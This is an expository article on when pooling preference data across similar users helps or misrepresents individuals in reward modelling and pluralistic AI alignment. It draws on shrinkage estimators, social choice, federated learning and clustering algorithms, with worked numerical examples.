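# Pooling preference data across similar users: when it is safe, whom it misrepresents, and what it means for pluralistic AI alignment

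## What it means to pool people's preferences

Pooling preference data means estimating what one person wants from records of what other people chose. Recommender systems have worked this way since the 1990s, and developers of AI assistants do the same when they train a model on the judgments of many people. Developers pool data because one person rarely gives a system enough choices to learn from.

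Suppose a new user of a chat assistant has compared five pairs of answers to questions about cooking and travel, and picked the shorter answer four times. The system also has thousands of comparisons from people who made similar choices. When most of those people ask about a medicine, they want the dose without a list of warnings. If the assistant uses their data to predict her preferences, it will leave out the warnings for her too. If she shares their preference, the assistant suits her from the first day. But she may like short recipes and still want to read every warning about a medicine, in which case the system has replaced her preference with other people's. Her five comparisons aren't enough to determine which is true, because none of them involved medicine.

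### From choices to a reward model

Each of her five records is a pairwise comparison, a note of which of two options a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The participant preferred the second answer, but the record doesn't show whether this was because of the correct name or the careful tone. Developers collect data in this form because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

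Behind the choices lies utility, a number for how much a person values an option. (In AI training the usual word is reward.) Nobody observes utility directly, so a model has to connect it to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

If the new user values a short answer at 3 and a long one at 2, the difference is 1 and she picks the short one with probability 0.73. With utilities of 13 and 12 the probability is the same, so comparisons can measure differences in utility but not its absolute level. Five choices also establish little, because a person with that 0.73 probability will still pick the long answer in three or more of five such comparisons about one time in eight.

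To predict which new answers she will prefer, a system needs to know what she likes about the ones she has seen. A preference vector represents this as a list of weights for how much a person values each feature of an option. Suppose the features are detail and formality, and her weights are 1.5 and −0.5. An answer with one more unit of each than another is worth 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 more to her, which again gives a probability of 0.73 that she prefers it. In a language model, the features are numbers that the network computes from the text. LLaMA 7B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 4,096 of them, and five choices are too few to determine that many weights.

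Recent methods reduce how much has to be learned from each user's own data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on one of them, LoRe, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025. In LoRe, all users share one set of reward directions, and each user has her own weights on them. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the resulting rewards into choice probabilities. Other users' comparisons help determine the directions, so a user's own comparisons mainly have to determine her weights. However, the model cannot represent a preference that lies outside the shared directions.

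A reward model learns from people's comparisons of outputs to predict how highly they would rate an output, including outputs that nobody has rated. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these predictions to train a language model. Developers first train the language model to imitate good human-written answers, then fit a reward model to comparisons. Finally, they adjust the language model's policy, the rule by which it chooses its outputs, so that its answers score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. Standard RLHF assumes that all the annotators, the people who supply the comparisons, share one reward function.

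### Learning what one person wants and deciding for many

Researchers use the word "aggregation" for both pooling and social aggregation. Pooling combines the comparisons of similar users to estimate the preferences of one of them, as in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025). Social aggregation combines several people's preferences into one decision that applies to all of them. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), for example, aggregation means combining the reward functions of people who disagree into a single model.

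Pooling addresses a factual question, whether the new user wants the warnings, and enough comparisons from her on the subject would settle it. Social aggregation remains a problem even when everyone's wishes are fully known, because somebody still has to decide whose wishes prevail and by how much. Economists have studied that problem for decades as social choice theory. Its best-known result, Arrow's impossibility theorem, shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a certain short list of fairness and rationality conditions at once. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, draw a similar line between generalizing a set of preferences to new outputs and deciding how to combine preferences. They found that RLHF research had focused almost exclusively on generalization, which is reasonable only if the evaluators do not disagree in ways that matter.

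A minority can lose out in either act. Suppose 100 people use the assistant, and 80 want answers about medicines without warnings while 20 want the warnings. If the 20 have given few comparisons, pooling may fill the gaps in their profiles with the preferences of the 80, so that their profiles wrongly record a wish for no warnings. Now suppose all 100 profiles are accurate, but a hospital has to set one default for every patient. If everyone feels equally strongly and the hospital picks the answer with the highest average utility, the 20 get no warnings.

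Changing how the hospital chooses a default does not correct errors in the patients' profiles, and correcting the profiles does not change how the hospital chooses. The hospital could drop the average and pick the default under which the worst-served patient does best. But if pooling has already replaced the 20 patients' preferences with those of the 80, all 100 profiles match, and the new rule cannot identify the patients it is meant to protect. If engineers instead gathered enough data to make every profile accurate, the hospital would still have to set one default, and a rule that maximizes the average would still choose the one that suits the 80. Accurate profiles are enough only where the assistant can answer each patient differently and no common decision is necessary.

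Checking only a model's prediction for the whole population can miss errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case of two equal-sized groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages correctly predicts 50% support overall but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

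Standard RLHF performs both acts in a single fit, which makes them hard to tell apart in practice. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which one user prefers a formal answer, another prefers a casual one, and a shared reward model scores the two answers about equally, satisfying neither user. When one group is larger, the result tilts toward that group. Suppose the 80 value the answer without warnings 2 units above the other, the 20 value it 2 units below, and everyone supplies the same number of comparisons. The combined data then favor the answer without warnings about 73% of the time, so the fitted difference is close to 1, which is half the correct value for the 80 and has the wrong sign for the 20.

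Training a policy on that reward pushes the assistant towards leaving the warnings out for everyone. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, call what the reward model learns a "single majoritarian compromise". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that such averaging smooths over legitimate differences, and so rejects the description of it as democratic, which developers often use. The objection is strongest where no common decision was needed. Where a system must act once for everybody, some compromise is unavoidable, but people can at least choose the rule for reaching it. When a single model is fitted to everyone's preferences, the statistical method determines that rule.

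### Separate models, one model, or groups

A developer with comparisons from many people can fit one model for each person, one for everybody, or one for each group of similar people.

If data were plentiful, the obvious choice would be to give each person a separate model fitted only to their own judgments, but data seldom are. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which tests a method for personal reward models, uses a version of PRISM with 1,287 users who average six dialogues each, even after users with fewer than six were removed. The same experiments also use judgments about summaries of Reddit posts, including about 3,750 comparisons from each of 40 heavy annotators. Separate models are realistic for those 40, but the ordinary user of an assistant is far more likely to resemble the people in PRISM, and a model fitted to six dialogues will fit a good deal of random variation.

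Full pooling, which fits one model to everybody, has the opposite weakness. Chance has little effect because there is so much data, but the model estimates a blend of preferences that may describe none of the users, and adding more people does not remove that error. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues call the result a "one-size-fits-none policy". Full pooling is still the best of the three options where people agree, as when nearly all users who ask who the president is want the correct name.

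Group models are meant to get some of the benefits of both a single shared model and separate models for each person. Park and colleagues describe the choice of how much to pool as a trade-off between bias, the systematic error from treating different people as the same, and variance, the scatter from having little data. The amount of each depends on how much data the system has and on the preference gap, which is the distance between two people's true preference vectors.

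Grouping users also creates problems. The system has to sort people using the same limited data that made borrowing from other users attractive, so it may place the new user with people who share her taste in recipes and little else. Using finer groups reduces that risk but leaves fewer observations in each. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can then produce false differences between groups on questions they answer alike, and so reproduce a stereotype.

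Developers can mix the options. Partial pooling, which statisticians also call shrinkage, moves the estimate of a person's preferences part of the way towards a group's, and further when she has given few comparisons. LoRe instead combines shared directions with personal weights. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements each user's few comparisons with a shared pool of unlabelled responses and generates preference labels for them to fit that user. The pool supplies more text to learn from, but the generated labels can be no better than the estimate of the user's preferences used to produce them.

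Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve or represent people whose values differ, instead of one average person. Its advocates, including Sorensen, Moore and colleagues in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), treat differences between people as information about what a system should do, and fault standard RLHF for treating them as noise. Pluralistic alignment takes several forms, and better pooling alone does not achieve them. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a system can predict one user's preferences accurately without representing the disagreements in a population, and can match a population without suiting any particular user.

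### Where the practice comes from

In computing, pooling preferences began as a way to help people who had too much to read. In a 1992 article in Communications of the ACM, David Goldberg and three co-authors described Tapestry, a system for filtering streams of messages, and called their approach collaborative filtering. Tapestry's users chose whose opinions to follow. For example, a reader could ask for articles that a colleague named Joe had called excellent.

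*GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes software that predicted how readers of Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion boards, would rate new articles. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and the software calculated how closely each pair of readers' ratings of the same articles correlated. It then predicted a reader's score for a new article from other people's ratings, weighted by those correlations. A high rating from someone who usually disagreed with the reader lowered the prediction. The paper contrasts this with an earlier system by Maltz, which gave each article a single score for all readers. Because two people may agree about technical articles but not about jokes, GroupLens kept separate ratings for each discussion board. The four people in a pilot test noticed that it took time for the predictions to become useful.

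Statisticians had reached a related idea earlier. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, recount how Charles Stein proved in 1956 that when there are three or more averages to estimate, the standard method of estimating each one separately is not the best way to minimize their total error. In 1961 Stein and Willard James gave a better method, which shrinks all the estimates towards a common point. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, applied this method and later versions of it to real data, including the batting averages of 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times. Shrinking those averages towards the group's gave better predictions of the rest of the season overall. The guarantee covers only the total error, so for any single player the shrunken estimate may be worse than the player's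 own average.

Marketing researchers had the same shortage of data that AI developers have now. Allenby and Rossi, in *Hierarchical Bayes Model*, note that people often tire after 15 to 20 answers in a conjoint survey, which asks them to judge products described by their features. The remedy was to apply partial pooling to preferences with a hierarchical model, which treats the weights each customer gives those features as a draw from a population and estimates the population and the individuals together. This method was in wide use well before anyone trained a chatbot.

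Early reward models for language models, including the one behind OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, combined many annotators' preferences into one score for everyone, as Maltz's system had. Personal reward models returned to the GroupLens approach, and in 2024 Park and colleagues worked out how much data such models need under stated assumptions. Liu, Shi and Sun think the harder question for statisticians is whether to estimate an average utility, a subgroup's, an individual's, or some aggregate that is robust to conflicting preferences. They also ask when comparisons this sparse and contradictory make any of those quantities identifiable, meaning recoverable in principle from unlimited data of the same kind.

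## When other people's data improve the estimate of one person

Other people's data improve the estimate of one person's preference if they reduce random error by more than they bias the estimate towards other people's preferences. This tradeoff is easiest to see when the system has to estimate only one number, such as how useful the new user of the chat assistant finds the warnings in answers about medicines. Suppose she rates these warnings, and each rating equals her true value plus random noise.

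### The break-even gap

One person gives n ratings and other people give m. Each rating has noise with variance s², and everyone else shares a true value that differs from hers by g, the preference gap. If the system averages only her ratings, its estimate is right on average but varies by chance, with an expected squared error of s²/n.

Full pooling averages all n + m ratings as if she had given every one. Chance variation falls to s²/(n + m), but the average no longer centres on her true value. The others contribute a share m/(n + m) of the ratings, so they pull it away by mg/(n + m). The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of this bias:

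s²/(n + m) + (mg/(n + m))²

Pooling helps if this comes to less than s²/n. Rearranging the inequality gives a short condition:

g² < s²(1/n + 1/m)

Suppose she has given 10 ratings and other people have given 1,000 (n = 10, m = 1,000), with s = 1. Her own ratings alone give an error of 0.100. Pooling cuts the error to 0.040 if the gap is 0.2, but raises it to 0.246 if the gap is 0.5. The two methods break even at a gap of 0.318, and unlimited ratings from other people would lower that only to 0.316. The number of ratings she has given matters far more. Pooling stops helping once she has five ratings if the gap is 0.5, and once she has 26 if the gap is 0.2.

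A pairwise comparison carries less information than such a rating. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an estimate of the difference in utility from n comparisons of the same two options has a variance of roughly 4/n at best, which corresponds to s = 2. With ten comparisons from her and 1,000 from others, the break-even gap is about 0.64, enough to move her from an even split between the options to choosing one of them 65% of the time.

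The system can only estimate the true gap by subtracting the others' average rating from hers, and both averages contain noise. The variance of the observed gap is s²/n + s²/m, so its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is the square root of s²(1/n + 1/m), which is exactly the break-even gap. Near the boundary, the data aren't enough to determine whether pooling is safe. If her true gap is 0.2, she belongs in the pool, but the observed gap will still exceed the break-even gap of 0.32 about 41% of the time. Collecting more of her ratings shrinks the standard error, but it shrinks the break-even gap equally.

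A wrong choice at the boundary adds little error, because the two errors are almost equal there. Pooling does more harm when the true gap is somewhat larger. At a true gap of 0.5, it makes her error two and a half times as large, yet the observed gap will fall below 0.32 about 28% of the time. A developer who pooled her data unless the difference passed a conventional 5% significance test would pool it about 65% of the time at that gap. Any similarity threshold, the largest gap at which an algorithm will still pool two users, has to allow for this uncertainty.

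### Moving part of the way

The system need not choose between all of the others' data and none. It can put a weight w on the others' average and 1 − w on hers, which gives an expected squared error of

(1 − w)²s²/n + w²(s²/m + g²)

The weight that makes this smallest is

w = (s²/n) / (s²/n + s²/m + g²)

The formula compares two estimates of her true value by their expected squared error, which is s²/n for her own average and s²/m + g² for the others' average. With the same numbers as before, the three methods compare as follows.

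| True gap | Her data alone | Full pooling | Best partial pooling | Weight on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 71% |
| 0.32 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.246 | 0.072 | 28% |
| 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.981 | 0.091 | 9% |

With the right weight on other people's data, partial pooling always estimates a person's preferences more accurately than her own data alone, even when she differs so much from the group that full pooling would give a very poor estimate. Its advantage over both other methods is largest at the break-even gap, where full pooling and her own data alone are equally accurate. There, moving her estimate about halfway toward the group average cuts the error in half.

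However, the right weight depends on the size of the gap g, though not on its direction. (If the system also knew the direction, it could correct the others' average.) A wrong guess about the size can undo the benefit of using other people's data. If the system assumes a gap of 0.2 and the true gap is 0.5, it puts 71% of the weight on the others, and the error in her estimate is 0.135, which is higher than if the system had ignored them.

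Ten ratings from each of many people can be enough to estimate how much people typically differ from one another, even though ten ratings are too few to tell us much about how far any one person is from everyone else.

### Learning how much to shrink

Suppose there are N users, each with an average rating z that has noise variance v. Their true values lie around a population mean M with variance A. If the system knew M and A, the best estimate for a user would be

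M + (A / (A + v)) × (z − M)

This is the partial-pooling rule with the population's typical squared gap, A, in place of her own g². If A equals v, every estimate moves halfway to the mean, and the total squared error falls by half (Efron, 2010, *The Future of Indirect Evidence*).

James and Stein's 1961 method, now called the James–Stein estimator, replaces M and A with quantities that the system can calculate. The observed averages differ partly because people differ and partly because of noise, so their variance is about A + v. A system that knows v can work out how much of the spread reflects real differences. In the version that shrinks towards the users' overall average z̄, the estimate for each user is

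z̄ + (1 − (N − 3)v/S) × (z − z̄)

where S is the sum of all the users' squared distances from z̄. If the users' averages differ no more than noise would make them differ, the estimator moves everyone nearly all the way to z̄. If they differ widely, it hardly moves anyone. Having to learn A from the data has a modest price. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a chapter of Efron's book on large-scale inference, gives the case of ten users with A equal to v, shrunk towards a point fixed in advance. Their total error is 20% higher than it would be if A were known.

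This derivation assumes that users' true values follow a bell curve, but Stein's result does not. With at least four users, equal noise variances and normally distributed noise, the estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true values are. This is because noise spreads out the observed averages. The sum of their squared distances from z̄ is, on average, (N − 1)v larger than the sum of the true values' squared distances from their own mean, and pulling the averages towards z̄ corrects for this extra spread. Vassend and colleagues point out that the improvement is small when the true values are far apart, though it never vanishes.

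The gain can be large, as it was for the 18 baseball players studied by Efron and Morris. Each player's early batting average was his share of successes in 45 attempts. The estimator moved these averages toward the group's average, keeping only 21% of the original distance. This reduced the total squared error in predicting the rest of the season from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale where chance variation in each early average had a standard deviation of about 1. The shrunken estimate was closer than the early average to the player's later results for 15 players and further away for three.

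The method does not require equal amounts of data. Efron and Morris also used it to estimate rates of an infection in 36 cities in El Salvador. The estimate for a city with few tests moved from 29% above the expected rate to 4% above, while the estimate for a well-sampled city moved only from 21% above to 19% above.

### The person who really is unusual

Roberto Clemente, a star who had succeeded in 40% of his early attempts, was one of the three players whose predictions got worse. The estimator lowered his average from .400 to .290, and he then batted .346. This made the prediction only slightly worse, with an error of .056 instead of .054. But anyone who knew his record from other years would have expected the estimator to lower his average too much. Efron uses the term "Clemente problem" for cases like this, where the estimate for an unusually good hitter relies too much on data from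 less talented players.

A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows a larger loss. Nine of its ten true values lie between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth is 4. Over 1,000 runs, shrinkage reduced the average squared error for all nine but nearly doubled it for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04. The total across all ten still fell from 10.12 to 8.13.

The possible harm to one person grows with the size of the pool. Suppose that all but one of k people share the same true value, and the exception differs from it by d standard errors of her own average. S, measured in squared standard errors, is then about k + d², so the estimator removes roughly k/(k + d²) of her distance from the group. The resulting bias, kd/(k + d²), is largest when d = √k, where it equals √k/2 and its square is k/4. Efron and Morris also report that the expected squared error for one person can reach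 about k/4 times what her own data alone would give. In a pool of 100 users, that is 25 times for someone ten standard errors from the rest. Someone even further from the group is harmed less, because her distance increases S and so weakens the shrinkage for everyone.

To limit this harm, Efron and Morris proposed "limited translation" estimators. These follow the James–Stein estimate unless it would move a person more than a set distance from their own average, in which case they stop at that distance. For the 18 players, a limit of 0.68 standard errors lowers the worst expected error for any individual from 4.60 to 1.52 times the expected error of using his own data alone, and it keeps 80% of the overall reduction in expected error. Clemente's prediction becomes .351, close to the .346 he achieved. With a looser limit of one standard error, his prediction is .334, and the total error for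 all 18 players is lower than with full James–Stein shrinkage.

The limit made the prediction worse for Thurman Munson, who succeeded in 18% of his early attempts and then batted .316. Every method had a larger error for him than for any other player. James–Stein shrinkage raised his prediction to .244, but the tighter limit held it at .218. Clemente's early average was high largely because he was exceptional, while Munson's was low largely because he was unlucky, and 45 attempts were too few to tell skill from luck. Limiting shrinkage therefore improves estimates for people who really are unusual, but worsens them somewhat for people whose data only make them look unusual.

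The same choice arises when a system assumes that people come in types. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, warn that methods with good total error may "fail spectacularly for some subpopulations or individuals". They revive a 1952 proposal by Hodges and Lehmann, which minimizes the average error while capping the expected error for every person, whatever their true value. The cap is mathematically equivalent to assuming that some fraction of people come from an unknown population and preparing for the worst such population. In one example, the starting assumption is that every true value is either −2 or 2. Without a cap, the expected error for someone who fits neither type can be arbitrarily large. If the method allows for a fifth of people coming from elsewhere, the worst expected error is about 1.67 times the error from using only the person's own data. Modern optimization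 software makes such rules practical to compute for almost any starting assumption about the population.

### Which people belong in the pool

Stein's theorem cannot help a developer choose whom to include, because it holds even for unrelated quantities. Vassend and colleagues retell an example in which Efron and Morris added the percentage of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. If 40% of sampled cars are foreign, shrinkage pulls that figure towards the overall average of about 27%, and the expected total error still falls. The theorem also holds if the researcher instead records the 60% that are domestic, but shrinkage pulls that figure towards 27% too, so the two estimates no longer add up to 100%. A preference system would face a similar difficulty if it recorded some people's liking for long answers and other people's liking for short ones, then shrank all the numbers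 towards one average.

Vassend and colleagues conclude that whether to combine estimates depends partly on what the estimator is for. Someone who wants the lowest total error across several problems should combine them, while someone who cares about each problem for its own sake does not have that reason to. A Bayesian who believes that the quantities are unrelated would not combine them even to reduce the total error. Minimizing total error is a natural goal for a developer who reports average accuracy over all users. The user who wants her warnings gains nothing from better predictions about strangers. She has reason to accept pooling only if the other users in the pool probably resemble her, which Stein's theorem does not guarantee.

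Evidence that cases are similar has to come from the data or from outside knowledge, and the choice of group can substantially change the results. Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous Inference*, examines brain scans that compared six children with dyslexia and six without at 15,443 locations. Applied to the whole brain, a standard method set to keep false alarms to about a tenth of its findings flagged 198 locations, nine of them in the back half. Applied to each half separately, it flagged 281 in the front and none in the back. Pooling the two halves had therefore hidden findings in the front and produced doubtful ones in the back.

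Most of the 198 locations lay in a band where all the readings were shifted upwards, perhaps because of the scanner. When Efron compared a band of 1,956 locations with its own typical values, none stood out. Analysing a narrower group can thus remove a false difference that a broader group creates, but Efron cautions that groups of fewer than a few hundred cases may be too small for a fully separate analysis.

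A known characteristic sometimes lets us use everyone's data without treating everyone as alike. Efron describes doctors who had measured the kidney function of 157 volunteers but could not test a 55-year-old potential donor. The only 55-year-old volunteer scored −0.01, but a line fitted to all the volunteers' ages and scores predicted −1.46 for that age. Efron thinks most statisticians would prefer the line's prediction. The James–Stein estimator can shrink individual estimates towards such predictions instead of towards the overall average. An assistant could likewise predict how much a user wants warnings based on, say, whether she has medical training, then use her own ratings to adjust for the part of her preference that her training doesn't explain.

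### When to join a pool

If people can choose whether to share, who would join whom depends on the break-even condition. *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) studies this choice in federated learning, where participants such as hospitals or phones fit models to their own data and share only the fitted models. The goal of each participant is the lowest expected error on its own data. Participants know how many observations they have, but not how far their true values lie from the others'.

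When all participants have the same number of observations n, the best grouping depends on the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the true values between participants. Everyone does best in a single pool if n is below this ratio, and alone if n is above it. This is the earlier break-even condition with an average squared gap in place of g². In the paper's example, the ratio is 10. Three participants with five observations each have an expected error of 2 alone, 1.5 in a pair and 1.3 all together. With 25 observations each, the expected error is 0.4 alone and 0.8 all together.

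When participants have unequal amounts of data, their interests conflict. In the next case, A and B have five observations each and C has 25.

| Arrangement | Error for A | Error for B | Error for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| A with B, C alone | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| B with C, A alone | 2 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

B does better pooling with A than with C, even though C has more data. In a pool with C, most of the data come from C, so the shared estimate mainly describes C. C would like to pool with just one of the other two, but A and B prefer each other. The only stable arrangement is for A and B to pool and C to stay alone.

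Partial pooling removes much of this conflict. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that if each participant can mix the shared model with its own in the best proportion, joining always gives it a lower expected error than staying alone. If each can also choose a separate weight for every other participant, they all do best in a single pool of everyone. But the gains are uneven. In an example where three participants have 30 observations each and a fourth has 300, the error falls from 0.333 to 0.269 for each of the three, and only from 0.0333 to 0.0325 for the fourth.

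These guarantees average over the true values that a participant might have. Donahue and Kleinberg note that a participant whose true value lies far from the mean might do much worse than expected. A user who already knows that her tastes are uncommon therefore cannot rely on the proof that joining helps.

A similar threshold limits what any method can guarantee when estimating a full preference vector, which has many weights. In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) measure how much people differ by R², the average squared distance between each person's best model and the average of those models. They look for the smallest worst-case error any method could achieve, up to constant factors. With K people and N observations in total, the error is of order 1/N + R² for one global model and K/N for separate local models. If R² is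 below roughly K/N, no method can improve on the global model's worst-case error by more than a constant factor. If R² is above that level, the same is true of the local models. K/N is one divided by the average number of observations per person, so at ten observations each it is 0.1, almost the squared break-even gap in the ratings example. The result is also directly relevant to comparisons, because the hard case in the proof is a logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model.

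Partial pooling may still have a role, because the theorem ignores constant factors. In the single-number example, the better of full pooling and separate estimates has at most twice the error of the best partial pooling, but a user might notice a factor of two. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated methods may do better in practice. They also analyse FedProx, a form of partial pooling that fits a model to each person with a penalty for differing from a shared model. They could not prove that FedProx matches the best possible guarantee at intermediate levels of difference, but they conjecture that it does.

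A developer who doesn't know R² can still apply the theorem by fitting both kinds of model and keeping whichever has the lower average error on held-back test data. But Chen and colleagues show that a low average error does not by itself ensure a low error for each person: among 100 people with equal data, one person's error could in principle be 100 times the average. Their guarantee for individuals requires everyone to lie within R of the average model, so a single distant person can raise the R it needs. Testing both models on that person's own held-back data would directly compare how well each works for that person, but someone with ten ratings can hold back only a few, and such a small test could easily favour the wrong model.

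## How algorithms decide which users are similar enough

Clustering algorithms decide which users' data to pool, since a developer with thousands of users cannot inspect every pair. The algorithms estimate a preference vector for each user, then link two users if the distance between their estimates is small relative to the uncertainty in both. Each user's final estimate then draws on the data of the users linked to her.

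Most of these algorithms treat a pair of users in much the same way when both have provided plenty of data. They differ when there is too little data to tell whether the two users are alike. Some pool the pair's data until a difference appears, while others keep the data separate until a similarity appears.

### Cutting links and adding links

*Online Clustering of Bandits* (Gentile, Li and Zappella, 2014) presents an algorithm that starts by pooling all users. It serves one user at a time, recommends one item from a set, and observes only the user's response to that item. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because the system can learn an option's value only by trying it. The paper also assumes that users fall into a few types, each with its own preference vector, but the number of types and each user's type are unknown.

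The CLUB algorithm starts by linking every user to every other. It keeps a separate estimate of each user's preferences, with a margin of error that shrinks each time it serves that user. It then removes the user's link to anyone whose estimate differs from theirs by more than the two margins combined. It treats users who remain connected as one cluster and fits a single model to all their data.

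In the version that Gentile and colleagues ran, the margin after T rounds is a tuning constant times √((1 + ln(1 + T))/(1 + T)). If the constant is 1, the margin is 0.56 after ten rounds, 0.24 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000. After ten rounds each, two users stay linked unless their estimates are more than 1.11 apart. That is more than half the largest possible distance between two preference vectors, which is 2 because the theory gives every vector a length of 1. After 1,000 rounds each, a distance of 0.18 is enough to separate them.

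A new user of such a system starts with full pooling and moves into smaller groups as evidence about her accumulates. If she keeps coming back, a wrong link does only temporary harm. Starting with all users linked also means the developer doesn't have to estimate the smallest gap between user types. Gentile and colleagues point out that an algorithm starting with no links would need some information about that gap to tell when two users' estimates were close enough to join.

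Many systems have to learn from a fixed set of past records, so they can't use new data to correct a wrong link. *Offline Clustering of Linear Bandits* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two algorithms for this case, using numerical ratings. Like CLUB, Off-CLUB starts with all users linked and cuts the links between those who are demonstrably different. Off-C²LUB starts with no links and adds one only if two users are demonstrably closer than a similarity threshold, which the developer has to supply. The paper recommends Off-CLUB when every user has given plenty of data and the gap between types is unknown, and Off-C²LUB when data are scarce.

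### From comparisons to a policy

Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues extended the link-adding method from ratings to pairwise comparisons. Their algorithm, Off-C²PL, takes a fixed set of comparisons from many users and produces a policy for one of them, such as the new user of the chat assistant.

The algorithm first fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each user's comparisons, with a penalty that keeps the weights from becoming extreme when there are few data. It then calculates a confidence radius for each user, which is how far her estimated preference vector may plausibly lie from the true one. The radius depends on how much information her data provide about the direction they cover least. If she has compared 500 pairs of answers that differ in length but never in their warnings, her radius stays large, because she could still hold almost any view about warnings.

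Next comes the link test. Off-C²PL links two users if

estimated distance < threshold − α × (radius of one + radius of the other)

where α is at least 1, and a larger α makes the test stricter. Suppose that α is 1, the threshold is 0.5, and both users have a radius of 0.1. The right-hand side is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so they pass if their estimates are less than 0.3 apart. Their true vectors can be further apart than the estimates by at most the two radii together, which is 0.2. Any pair that passes therefore has a true preference gap below 0.5, as long as both radii hold.

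If both radii are 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. No distance is negative, so even two users with identical estimates fail. This is deliberate, because their true preferences could still be 0.6 apart.

The table compares the same threshold with Off-CLUB's rule for several pairs. Off-CLUB cuts a link when the estimated distance exceeds the sum of the radii.

| Radius of each user | Estimated distance | Range of the true gap | Start linked and cut | Start unlinked and add |
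|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.35 | pooled | pooled |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.45 | separate | pooled |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 | separate | separate |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.65 | pooled | separate |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0 to 1.00 | pooled | separate |

With small radii, the adding rule can be more permissive than the cutting rule. At a distance of 0.25, for example, the data show that two users differ, but by less than the developer tolerates, so the adding rule pools them and the cutting rule does not. With large radii, the cutting rule pools two users who may be as much as 1.0 apart, while the adding rule pools nobody. The adding rule therefore protects users with little data from bad neighbours, but it also prevents them from borrowing data, which they need to do more than other users.

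After linking similar users, Off-C²PL pools each user's comparisons with those of her direct neighbours and fits one Bradley–Terry model to the combined data. Every comparison counts equally, so if a user has given 50 comparisons and a neighbour has given 5,000, the neighbour's choices outnumber hers by 100 to one. The algorithm is selective about whose data enters the pool, but it then applies full pooling, without the shrinkage that would give the user's own data extra weight.

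In the last step, the algorithm chooses a policy cautiously. It estimates how much utility each policy would give the user, then subtracts a penalty that is larger when the policy relies on features that the pooled data cover poorly. If two styles of answer look equally good but one rarely appears in the comparisons, the algorithm picks the other.

However, the penalty accounts only for random error, not for the bias that dissimilar neighbours introduce, and it shrinks as the pool grows. When the algorithm links the wrong people, it therefore treats its estimate as more certain even though the estimate may have become less accurate.

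### Chains of similar users

Suppose three users put weights of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 on warnings, and each has given so much data that the radii are negligible. With a threshold of 0.5, the middle user is linked to both of the others, but they are not linked to each other. CLUB treats all users who are connected, directly or through other users, as one cluster, so it would pool all three here. With equal data from each user, the pooled estimate is about 0.4, which is right for the middle user and wrong by 0.4 for the other two. If each user pools only with direct neighbours, the estimates are about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which halves the error for the two outer users.

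Pooling data across longer chains of linked users can introduce more error. *Online Clustering of Bandits with Misspecified User Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that if linked users may differ by up to a certain tolerance, two users h links apart may differ by up to h times as much. Its algorithm still starts with all users linked and then removes links, but it uses data only from a user's direct neighbours. Off-C²PL also uses only direct neighbours' data.

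Chains also magnify the effect of a single mistake. Gentile and colleagues illustrate CLUB with 11 users of four types, at a point when the algorithm has found only two clusters. Links it has not yet cut connect a type with three members to a type with two, so it uses data from all five users when it serves one of the three. A larger population has more links to get wrong. For example, 80 people who dislike warnings and 20 who want them have 1,600 possible links between them. An algorithm that started with all of these links and correctly cut 99.9% would still leave one or two on average, and one is enough to merge all 100 people into one cluster. If the algorithm pools only direct neighbours, a remaining link affects only the two people it joins.

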